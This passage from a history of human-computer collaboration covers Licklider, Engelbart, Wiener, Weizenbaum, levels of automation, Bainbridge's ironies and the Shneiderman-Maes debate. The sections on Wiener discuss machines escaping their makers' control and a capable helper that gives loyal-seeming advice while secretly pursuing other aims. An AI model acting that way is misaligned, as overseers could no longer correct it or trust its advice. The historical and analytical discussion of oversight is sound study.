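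Licklider wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivations "at least in the early years", a qualification that people who quote his division of labour as a principle tend to leave out. He was predicting who would be better at what, and his argument is not a reason for people to keep setting the goals once machines can do it well. Anyone who wants people to keep that role has to argue for it on other grounds, such as the value of people running their own lives.

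### Engelbart's trained person

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmenting the intellect as raising a person's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions, including solutions to problems they previously could not solve. He had diplomats, lawyers and designers in mind as well as scientists, and problems that might last twenty minutes or twenty years.

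Engelbart started from the observation that everyone who functions in a modern society is already heavily augmented, and he divided this augmentation into four kinds. Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as a pencil or a computer. Language covers both the concepts into which people divide the world and the symbols they attach to them. Methodology means the procedures and strategies people use to organise their work. Training makes people good enough at using the other three. A typewriter, for example, does very little for someone who can't spell, has never seen a business letter and hunts for each key. Engelbart called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

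Engelbart treated all this as one system because of where he thought intelligence comes from. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the longer 1962 report from which he took the paper, he imagined a tour through a computer doing something sophisticated. A programmer explains the top few levels, down to basic machine commands. Designers and engineers continue through storage units and logic circuits to single transistors, and then physicists take over. None of them finds a part that contains the intelligence, which seems to lie in how the parts are organised. Engelbart thought the same was true of people, and that reorganising what they work with could therefore make them more effective without changing the brain.

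He pictured this organisation as a hierarchy of processes, each made up of smaller ones. His example was writing a memo, which involves planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Someone can do the first three in their head if the memo is short, but will want pencil, paper and several drafts if it is complicated. Writing the memo may be a small part of organising a committee, which may itself be part of changing a policy. Most of these processes are composite, meaning they use the abilities of both the person and an artifact.

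Writing a memo also requires the ability to call on the right process at the right time, which Engelbart named the executive capability. It can come from habit, strategy, rules of thumb, intuition or even prejudice, and it is where the methodology lies. Someone who types well but never works out what the memo is for has too little executive capability.

Engelbart imagined a writing machine to show how one new device can change the whole hierarchy. The machine is a fast electric typewriter that prints a hidden code with each character. When the writer runs a pencil-shaped reader along any line of an old draft, the machine types the line out again. This saves typing, and because copying takes so little effort, the writer can also write down thoughts in any order, see what they suggest, and assemble a new draft from the pieces. Keeping files of useful passages becomes worthwhile, and the files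 make possible more complicated ways of working that nobody would have attempted with scissors and paste. A change near the bottom of the hierarchy can therefore alter how someone thinks through a problem, and the new way of thinking may then make other low-level changes useful.

Licklider imagined a machine taking over the clerical 85 per cent of the work and leaving more time for thinking, whereas Engelbart thought the clerical work and the thinking shape each other. He hypothesised that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He asked how people's vocabulary would change, and how readily they would explore other people's fields, if everyone carried a device that found any dictionary definition in three seconds. He had no experimental evidence for the hypothesis and said the research programme should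 test it next.

In discussing executive capability, Engelbart compared the hierarchy to a chain of contractors, each of whom plans the work, hires subcontractors and supervises them, while only those at the bottom produce anything. A single person has to cover every level with the same limited attention, so he expected significant gains from a computer even if it only made the executive processes more effective. He wanted computers to help at all the higher levels.

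Augmentation can come close to substitution. A program that displays the unfinished steps of a project helps its user supervise the work. If the program also decides which step comes next, it takes over part of the supervision, and a user who always accepts its choice has little executive capability left to exercise. Engelbart drew no line between augmentation and substitution, but assumed that the person would remain the system's policy maker and goal setter, as well as its clerk and janitor.

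Engelbart was unsure what to call his aim. He at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification", then accepted it on the understanding that nobody's native intelligence would increase. In his view, the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of the trained person and their equipment. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a chemist or a machine found a compound, because the two found it together. This view also implies, though Engelbart didn't dwell on it, that a person can lose much of that intelligence when the equipment breaks or an employer takes it away.

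Engelbart remarked that in this sense the development of "artificial intelligence" had been "going on for centuries". He thought people could build useful systems from what already existed, without waiting for smarter computers or a theory of how the mind works.

### Two laboratories near Stanford

The journalist John Markoff wrote the best-known account of this history. In *What the Dormouse Said* (2005) and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), he describes two laboratories on either side of Stanford University in the 1960s. John McCarthy and his colleagues set out to build machines that could do what people do, while Engelbart's group tried to extend what people could do themselves. Markoff calls this contrast AI versus IA (intelligence augmentation) and traces two lasting traditions in computing back to it.

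This fairly describes what the two men wanted, but the dates don't fit a story of two camps that grew up in opposition to each other. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1962) recalled settling on his goal in 1951, four years before the Dartmouth proposal, when he was tired of his job at a government aeronautics laboratory. The letter went to the engineer Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 article "As We May Think" Engelbart had read in a Red Cross library on the Philippine island of Leyte. He told Bush that for years he had met almost nothing but negative reactions. He joined SRI in 1957, and from March 1961 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped pay for his study. McCarthy only moved from MIT to Stanford in 1962 and started his AI project there the following year.

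In October 1962 Licklider became the first head of the computing programme at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. He funded both McCarthy's project at Stanford and Engelbart, who received his first ARPA money in 1963. He also funded Project MAC at MIT, which developed time-sharing and supported Minsky's AI group. Funding research on both AI and tools for human thought was consistent with his 1960 paper, in which he expected human-computer symbiosis to fill the years before machines could think for themselves.

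Engelbart did not see AI researchers as opponents either, at least in 1962. In the programme he enclosed with his letter to Bush, he wrote that "perhaps the most useful work to guide our early activities" was in artificial intelligence and heuristic programming. He cited Newell, Shaw and Simon, a paper by McCarthy, and *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in which Minsky looked forward to "thinking aids". He also wanted a staff of eight to ten whose backgrounds included AI. He could learn from programs that solved problems by themselves because they showed how to break a problem into steps, and he wanted to help people through the same kind of steps.

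The division between laboratories was not strict, because SRI also did AI research. From 1966 to 1972, another group at the institute used ARPA money to build Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own movements. Markoff himself describes a programmer, Bill Duvall, who worked on Shakey and then joined Engelbart. McCarthy, on the AI side, had been one of the first people to propose time-sharing, without which Engelbart could hardly have let several people use a computer at once and get immediate responses.

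There was still some friction. Admirers of Engelbart like to tell of a conversation in which Minsky announces that he is going to make machines intelligent, and Engelbart asks what Minsky is going to do for the people. The story may have been embellished in retelling, but it reflects a real difference in priorities that persisted despite shared funding and borrowed techniques.

### The 1968 demonstration and what came after

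On 9 December 1968, Engelbart sat on a stage in San Francisco, in front of about a thousand computer specialists, and worked at a screen for ninety minutes. He used NLS (the "oN-Line System"), a program his group had built, to make a shopping list, sort the items into categories, hide and reveal parts of the list, and call up a map of the errands. He pointed at things with a mouse, which his colleague Bill English had built from Engelbart's design, and followed links from one piece of text to another. Then he worked on a shared document with a colleague in Menlo Park, about thirty miles away, whose face appeared on the same screen.

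Most people at the time used computers by handing in a stack of punched cards and coming back later for the results. Engelbart showed that a person could work directly with a computer on ordinary text, together with someone in another town. He had in effect built the imaginary writing machine and much else. The journalist Steven Levy later called the event "the mother of all demos". Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, several of whom came from Engelbart's group, developed the mouse and the on-screen document further in the 1970s, and Apple's Macintosh brought them to a mass market in 1984.

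Interactive computing was a great achievement, but only part of what Engelbart had set out to do. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity* states that technology was never the main focus of his research. He wanted people to get better at solving serious problems, and in 1962 he planned to measure this by giving people different combinations of computer services and working methods and comparing their performance on selected tasks. The institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* describes an even wider aim of making whole teams and organisations work "dramatically smarter". His group did run careful tests of pointing devices, in which practised users did best with the mouse, but these tests concerned the bottom of the hierarchy. The demonstration showed that people could rearrange text very quickly, but not whether this would help them reach better decisions.

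Engelbart's programme broke up in the 1970s, partly because of its own framework. Training was one of his four kinds of augmentation, so he was happy to ask a lot of his users. NLS had a large set of commands and a five-key pad that users played in chords with one hand. It was very fast for those who learned it, but most people would not put in the time without proof that it was worth it, and his proof was mainly the enthusiasm of existing users. Many of his younger colleagues preferred small personal computers that a beginner could manage to a powerful shared system for experts. Bill English left for Xerox in 1971, and others followed.

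Funding also became harder to get. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct relation to a military function, and ARPA began to expect more immediate results. AI laboratories came under the same pressure, so the change did not favor McCarthy's side. At SRI, however, managers put what remained of Engelbart's group under Bertram Raphael, an AI researcher who had worked on Shakey. Raphael arranged for the group to move to the company Tymshare in the late 1970s, and Tymshare sold NLS as an office system under the name Augment.

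The artifacts survived much better than the rest of H-LAM/T. They were easier to package and sell, because people can learn to use a mouse in a minute but need months to learn a new way of organising their thinking. Engelbart had partly expected this, writing in 1963 that new equipment would normally reach the market slowly, with only small changes to old procedures. He had hoped that a research programme could speed up the process by developing the methods and the machines together.

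## Early warnings about obedient machines and delegated judgment

Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart mostly assumed that whoever sets a machine's goals is in charge of it. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, doubted this because he thought people could lose control of a machine that did exactly what they had asked. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, came to worry that people would willingly hand over their judgement, even to machines that had no judgement of their own.

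### Speed, learning and late correction

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He also rejected the inference people drew from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in at any time and change what it does.

Wiener's first premise is that a machine may work so much faster than people can think that it finishes the job long before they understand what it was doing. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build and can always criticise it in theory, but the criticism is no use if it comes too late. By the time a driver reacts to what they see, for example, the car may already have hit the wall.

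The second premise is that learning machines develop strategies their makers did not foresee. Wiener's evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move as a sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also periodically reviews past games, works out which weights best match the games won rather than lost, and continues with those.

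Suppose a piece is worth 5 points and each square of mobility 1. Capturing a piece at the cost of three squares scores 5 − 3 = 2, which beats a quiet move that gains one square and scores 1. An opponent who notices this can use pieces as bait. If the program loses enough games this way, it might change the weights to 3 and 2. The capture now scores 3 − 6 = −3 and the quiet move scores 2, so the program makes the quiet move, although the programmer chose neither that move nor the new weights.

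After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the IBM program could beat the man who wrote it. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This was an overstatement, because the programmer had fixed the list of factors the program could weigh and could switch it off at any time. The program was also clumsy at the end of a game, because it used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. In the 1964 U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener himself said that it beat its inventor only "until he learned a little more about checkers". Still, the program shows that someone can write every rule in a program and be unable to predict what it will do, which is enough to support his argument.

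Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science*, the journal that had printed Wiener's article. Samuel argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. That was true of the checkers program, but Wiener's argument doesn't require a machine with a will, because a program can do great harm while following its programmer's rules.

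Wiener's third premise, that correction may come too late, follows from the first two. To avert a disaster, people need both a way to change the machine's course and the information that they should use it. He compared people who lack that information to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their bodies. His example from industry is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It produces a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner may go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

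The bottle factory fits the premises imperfectly, because it doesn't need to learn anything and six months is plenty of time for a person to react. The owner fails because he asked for output when he wanted profit, and because nobody told him how many bottles were in the warehouse. A weekly stock report would have prevented the failure. The problem is harder if the machine acts too fast for any report to arrive in time, or if its actions can't be undone. Wiener warned that in those cases people need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

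Wiener applied this to nuclear war. People could not train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and leave the country destroyed. In the U.S. News & World Report interview, Wiener said that people were asking for systems to tell them when to push the button. He wanted systems that would work out the consequences of pushing it in many different circumstances and tell them when not to push it. In effect, he wanted machines to help people think through the decision, and warned against simply obeying a machine's verdict.

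### The clever slave

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Slaveholders want a slave to be intelligent enough to help and subservient enough to obey, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his owner instead of obeying him. He believed that as machines became more capable, people would come closer to the catastrophe the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen, in which machines dominate humanity.

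Wiener's comparison doesn't prove his claim that slavery is self-contradictory, because he gives no argument that any sufficiently intelligent helper has aims that conflict with those of the person it serves. The Greek had reason to resist a man who owned him, but a good solicitor knows far more law than the client and uses it on the client's behalf. I. J. Good hoped that machines could be given the aim of serving human beings. If engineers could give a machine the aims of the person it works for, greater intelligence would make it a better servant.

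However, intelligent service conflicts with literal obedience. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a story Wiener mentions, an enchanted broom obeys an order to fetch water and nearly drowns the boy who gave it. If the owner of the bottle factory told a clever manager to make as many bottles as possible, the manager would stop the machines when the warehouse was full, disobeying the order for the owner's sake. An owner who wants this kind of help has to let someone else judge when an order no longer applies.

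The owner also can't easily tell whether the manager shares his aims. He sees only the advice and the results, and a manager who meant to cheat him later might for years give the same good advice as a loyal one. This gets harder to check as the manager's knowledge outgrows the owner's. The slave comparison therefore shows a tension that grows as the helper becomes more capable than the person in charge, even if the helper is loyal.

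A factory smart enough to understand what its owner wanted might have avoided the bottle disaster, but it would also have put him in a position more like the Roman's. Writers on AI safety later took up this problem when they argued over whether powerful AI could remain a tool.

### ELIZA and its users

Wiener thought people might also give up control out of laziness. In the 1964 interview he complained of "gadget worshipers" who expected machines to do everything, and said trouble would come from overworshiping the machine or being unwilling to make decisions. Weizenbaum soon saw something similar in people's reactions to a program that could not learn or plan.

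Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s. As he explained in his 1966 paper *ELIZA*, the program looks for keywords in what the user types and applies a rule attached to one of them. If a sentence contains "I am", for example, a rule can produce "How long have you been" followed by the rest of the sentence. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only the first two words, and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. If the program finds no keyword, it can reply with an empty remark such as "I see".

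The rules are in a separate script, so a new script gives the program a new character. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' words back on them. This role made the program's lack of knowledge hard to notice. A therapist who hears about a boat trip and replies "Tell me about boats" seems to have a reason for asking, but a friend who gave the same reply would seem very odd.

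In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA, which people now remember as the first chatbot, to be a platform for research into how people and machines converse, and especially into how people interpret and misinterpret what they read. Users who thought ELIZA understood them were therefore an example of what Weizenbaum wanted to study.

Weizenbaum was still shocked by how people reacted to ELIZA. The University of St Andrews lecture slide *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists three reactions that disturbed him: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. In the best-known case, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The web article *The Creator Who Turned Against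 His Creation* quotes his conclusion that even very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

These stories are only anecdotes, and "delusional" may be unfair to the secretary. She may have wanted privacy as people do when they write in a diary, without imagining that the program understood her. The therapists' reaction was better evidence for Weizenbaum's worry, because they had the professional standing to replace a person with a machine. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues, who had written a similar program, suggested that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour.

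### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum made his case in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. A short SSRC summary of the same title highlights the book's distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation, so it can in principle be programmed. Choosing comes from judgement, which can consider non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

If the law says that prisoners qualify for parole after serving half their sentence without breaking a rule, a computer can decide who qualifies. But if a prisoner is a week short and has a dying daughter, someone has to choose whether to make an exception. In Weizenbaum's view, that choice calls for compassion and wisdom, which computers lack.

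The boundary between deciding and choosing can shift. If legislators added a parole rule for prisoners with dying relatives, a computer could decide a case that used to need a choice. Weizenbaum could reply that the legislators made the choice when they wrote the rule. But a system trained on thousands of past parole rulings would also give an answer about such a prisoner, without anybody having written a rule for these cases. Whether that answer is called a decision or a choice, nobody would have considered whether the prisoner deserves mercy. The distinction is therefore more useful for asking whether a person has exercised judgement than for predicting what a machine can do.

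In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum quotes his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, so his case did not rest on a limit to machine intelligence. But he thought that a computer's intelligence must always be "alien" to ours in some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a person's.

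The book warns against two kinds of computer application. The first, which Weizenbaum called "obscene", puts a computer in a role that involves respect, understanding and love between people, such as psychotherapy. The second has irreversible side effects that people cannot entirely foresee, and he thought nobody should pursue it without a pressing human need that was hard to meet another way. His example was automatic speech recognition, then a US Defense Department project. He wrote that its chief sponsor saw it as a step towards an automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping.

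### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal and ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, was one of the book's targets. He reviewed it at length in 1976 and more briefly in *Physics Today* in January 1977. Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, protested to the magazine that having him review the book was letting "the wolf tend the sheep". McCarthy had a stake in the matter, but that doesn't make his objections wrong.

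McCarthy pointed out that Weizenbaum had set no limit on what computers could do, except in tasks that required understanding people. Weizenbaum's case against them was therefore mainly moral, and McCarthy thought it was largely invective. Weizenbaum called some applications obscene without showing that they were dangerous or would fail. He allowed scientists to model people as information processors, provided they admitted that such models can't capture any "authentically human concern", but McCarthy noted that Weizenbaum named no work that met this condition, which left researchers without an example of how to comply.

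McCarthy also objected to Weizenbaum's remark that anyone with a firm sense of their own identity has no need to ask how to act. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy found it menacing because he believed that applying it to a particular case would take a priesthood. This reliance on authority is the most serious problem with a morality based on disgust. People feel disgust at different things, and many once felt it at cutting up corpses to study anatomy. Someone who doesn't share the feeling has no argument to examine, so whoever has the most authority may end up deciding what counts as obscene.

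McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a psychotherapy program that cured people. He thought computers should not do things that nobody should do, but he did not count good treatment among them. He also thought the question was premature because no program could yet practice psychiatry, and he asked readers to imagine the 1976 presidential candidates debating it. He thought people should discuss the benefits and drawbacks of such options once they became concrete. He also warned that scientists who choose facts to support comforting views of the world lose much of their value to society.

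Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does the patient. He wrote that a surgeon needs some psychological distance to cut into living flesh but should still see the patient as a whole person. He thought it would be even worse to lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and feared that treatment by computer would necessarily do this. He argued that the resulting image of what it means to be human would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". The two men were closer than they thought, because McCarthy wanted people to weigh the harms and Weizenbaum named one that is easy to overlook, though he gave no evidence of how large it would be.

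He had a reason to distrust purely practical arguments. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, another lecture slide, retells his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing in Vietnam. They thought moral objections weren't enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They discussed only which method worked better, not whether people should be doing this at all.

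Weizenbaum's answer about the priesthood is weaker. He wrote that he had meant the opposite, since people don't need experts to tell them what is right. But when two people who are equally sure of who they are disagree about whether a hospital should buy a computer therapist, the hospital still has to decide whether to buy one.

His warning about irreversible side effects is more useful to the hospital, which could ask whether it could return to human therapists after a few years and whether it could help the same patients in some other way. But nobody could entirely foresee the effects of the telephone either, so the warning is a better argument for caution than for a ban. The warning also suggests a problem with McCarthy's advice to wait until the options are concrete, because by then people may already depend on the system. Wiener had made a similar point about factories and weapons.

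Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, was less critical of the book than his Stanford colleague McCarthy. Buchanan thought readers could benefit from its "challenge to sharpen our moral criteria". That seems fair, since the book is better at showing why people need such criteria than at supplying them.

### Which claims depended on the machines of the 1970s

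Some of Weizenbaum's claims depended on the state of computing at the time. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his argument that since nobody "now" had a way to make computers wise, people ought not "now" to give them "tasks that demand wisdom". This argument would not apply to a wise computer, though people would still have to judge whether it was wise.

Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA is also a poor guide to what later machines can do. The program's replies depended on a few keywords, so its lack of understanding is no evidence about today's language models, which solve problems in many fields and can discuss almost any subject.

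Weizenbaum's claim that computers are alien to human affairs is partly out of date. He was thinking of machines with very little exposure to human life, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They can describe grief in detail and give sensible advice about it. But they have not lost a parent or raised a child, and Weizenbaum thought that some understanding comes only from living a human life. Lacking it might matter when deciding whether to stop treating a dying patient, though it hardly matters when translating a letter.

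Speech recognition turned out to be more useful than he expected, for instance to deaf people who read live captions. But its success also makes his fear of eavesdropping more reasonable, because the eavesdropping he feared required the technology to work.

Weizenbaum shared Wiener's worry about relying on programs that nobody fully understands, and better machines have not removed it. In Weizenbaum's day, the problem was mostly large programs that many people had altered over the years. Training now sets billions of weights in a neural network, much as the checkers program set its few, and even the engineers who run the training can't tell from the weights what the system will do.

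Weizenbaum would have objected to machine psychotherapy even if it relieved every symptom, because he thought it would teach patients to see themselves as objects. His prediction that this would "necessarily" happen was too strong. Some people may find it easier to tell a machine about something they are ashamed of, and feel no less human for it. Researchers can study this now that many people confide in chatbots.

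Whether people should make certain choices themselves, even when a machine would choose just as well, depends on whether using one's own judgment has value apart from its results. Weizenbaum was sure that it does, but he mostly appealed to his readers to feel the same way.

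## How much to delegate: software assistants and levels of automation

Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed about whether computers should do certain jobs at all. Engineers who worked on underwater robots, chemical plants and office software expected a person and a computer to share a job, so they had the more practical problem of deciding how much the computer would do. They replaced the choice between tool and substitute with a scale, and some of them soon found that one scale was not enough.

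### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report that reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching depths where they could no longer work safely, and no robot could yet do an unfamiliar job by itself. The two MIT engineers were interested in a middle course called supervisory control, in which a computer acts alone for short periods while a person watches and can step in or give it new instructions.

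A student in their laboratory was building such a system. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided a mechanical arm to the nut and recorded a short program. The arm turned the nut half a circle, pulled, and repeated this if it met resistance. Once the nut came free, the operator regained control. The operator did not approve each turn but could take over at any moment by pulling on the controls.

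Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide work like this.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of having the computer carry it out. |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it. |
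| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the person should know. |
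| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all. |

Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person agrees, so the system is a tool. At level 6 it becomes an agent, because it acts unless somebody objects. A travel program at level 5 books the 9.40 train only if the traveller approves. At level 6 it announces that it will book the train at noon, and if the traveller is in a meeting until one and doesn't object, it buys the ticket. How much control the person has at level 6 depends on the length of the wait. The 1978 list allowed "plenty of time" to object, but a version from 2000 allows only a restricted time.

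Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, which is a poor measure of how much authority they have given up. Fischer mentions the camera systems that have replaced line judges at major tennis tournaments, whose calls neither the players nor the referee can challenge. Everyone on court learns the result at once, so the system is at level 7. A program that deletes old files and reports only on request is at level 8, even if its owner can restore every file. The players have less say over the outcome than the owner of the files, although their system is lower on the scale.

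### Four stages of a task

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, addressed a different weakness of the list. Most of its ten levels cover choosing and carrying out an action but leave out the earlier work of gathering and interpreting information. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it) and argued that designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

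In a hospital pharmacy, for example, software might collect prescriptions and test results and identify which drugs could interact dangerously. A pharmacist then decides what to dispense, and a robot fetches and packs it. Every stage except the decision is highly automated, so no single level of automation describes the pharmacy well.

Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to ask first how automating a stage would affect the people involved, including their workload, their skills and their awareness of what is going on. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its mistakes would do. The researchers accepted a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, but wanted less in decisions where a mistake could be disastrous.

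The stages depend on each other more than this advice suggests. If the pharmacy's software shows three suitable drugs and leaves out a fourth, the pharmacist makes the decision but has fewer options than they realise. A designer who wants to leave a decision to people therefore has to consider the earlier stages too.

It is also uncertain how well such models predict what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher's comments, agreed that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they found the gap between prediction and observation frustrating. They wanted researchers to spend less time on artificial situations and more on the problems of real operating environments. The levels and stages are still useful for describing a design, but they are less useful for predicting how well it will work.

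### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people may find their part of the job harder at higher levels of automation. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated whatever they could. This left operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, often an arbitrary collection, and with little support in doing them. Licklider had noticed in 1960 that semi-automatic systems left people with such tasks, but Bainbridge worked out how this affects the operator.

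Taking over from a computer requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. An operator who has spent a year watching a computer do this may be a beginner again, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

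The operator also needs to know what state the plant is in. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of the early 1980s were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. (Researchers have since looked for similar losses in people who use AI.)

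Watching for faults is difficult, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect faults, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

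Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the decisions are good. The computer takes more factors into account and works faster, so the operator cannot check each step as it happens. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement the company had considered inadequate.

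People can sometimes check a computer's decisions, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. A clerk who could never work out the best seating plan for 300 wedding guests can quickly see whether a plan puts two guests in the same chair. Bainbridge's objection applies best when checking takes the same judgement as deciding, such as when a doctor reviews a computer's advice on whether a frail patient should have an operation.

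She suggested that operators could run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't cover faults that nobody has foreseen. A plant that is cheap and simple to stop could shut itself down. If a failure could develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also suggested that where operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should make them at a pace and by methods that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

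In the experiments she cited, automation helped in some settings and hurt in others. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A third researcher observed that people let the computer take most of the responsibility when they had little to do and often overrode it when they were busy, which is probably the opposite of what a designer would want.

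*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that researchers who study human performance at work tend to treat its variability as a liability to remove or control, although few of their usual solutions would work without that variability. Bainbridge had already found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply the intelligence. Operators who only follow the manual can't help with a fault it doesn't cover.

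### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Chemical plant operators had to work with whatever automation the plant had, but by the 1990s designers of ordinary software were asking how much automation to offer their users. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records debates on this question at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted users to stay in control, while Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted them to delegate some tasks to software agents.

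Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for software in which people point at things on the screen, see the result within about a tenth of a second and can easily reverse it. He thought designers should make much more use of human eyesight by showing thousands of items at once. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotting their age against the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. Many cases had taken well over the 25 days the rules allowed. The chart also had some odd lines, which the researchers first took for a fault in the program. When they clicked on the points, they found that these young people had all come in on the same day, from the same county, on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman doubted that anybody could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in this way.

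His deeper reason was that he thought people who understand what a program is doing, and feel in control of it, will accept responsibility for the results. He thought talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer and would also rob them of the satisfaction of having done the job themselves.

Maes replied that the conditions in which direct manipulation had developed were disappearing. In the 1970s, a computer held a limited number of files, and its user had put each one where it was. On the World Wide Web, strangers were adding and moving things all the time. Users had changed too, from trained professionals to people who couldn't program a video recorder, and they had more and more to keep track of. She argued that people with too much to do eventually have to delegate, as professors do with students and assistants.

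Her group's Kasbah system let people delegate the sale of a second-hand CD. The owner could tell an agent to ask for $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out on the price until a two-month deadline. The agent negotiated with buyers or their agents while the owner did something else. It acted within limits the owner had chosen, and a bad deal would cost a few dollars. Maes deliberately worked on tasks where mistakes would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right.

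Maes also compared using an agent to taking a car to a mechanic. The driver gives up control of the details but still decides that the car needs fixing, and would not want to do the repair even with perfect instructions. Maes didn't mind that such a driver never learns about cars, because there would always be a mechanic to call and she wanted to learn about other things. That is a good answer for people who can always get help, but Bainbridge's operators were the people expected to provide the help, and they had nobody else to call.

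Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer than the title of the debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, since nobody can predict every film someone might want to see. She thought users should be able to bypass an agent, understand what it does and take back control when they want. She also agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible, with no cartoon character on the screen. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its users. He compared it to a car engine, which constantly adjusts itself under the bonnet while the driver turns the key and gets a predictable result. He praised Firefly, the film and music service that Maes had helped to found, but said he couldn't find any agents on its website.

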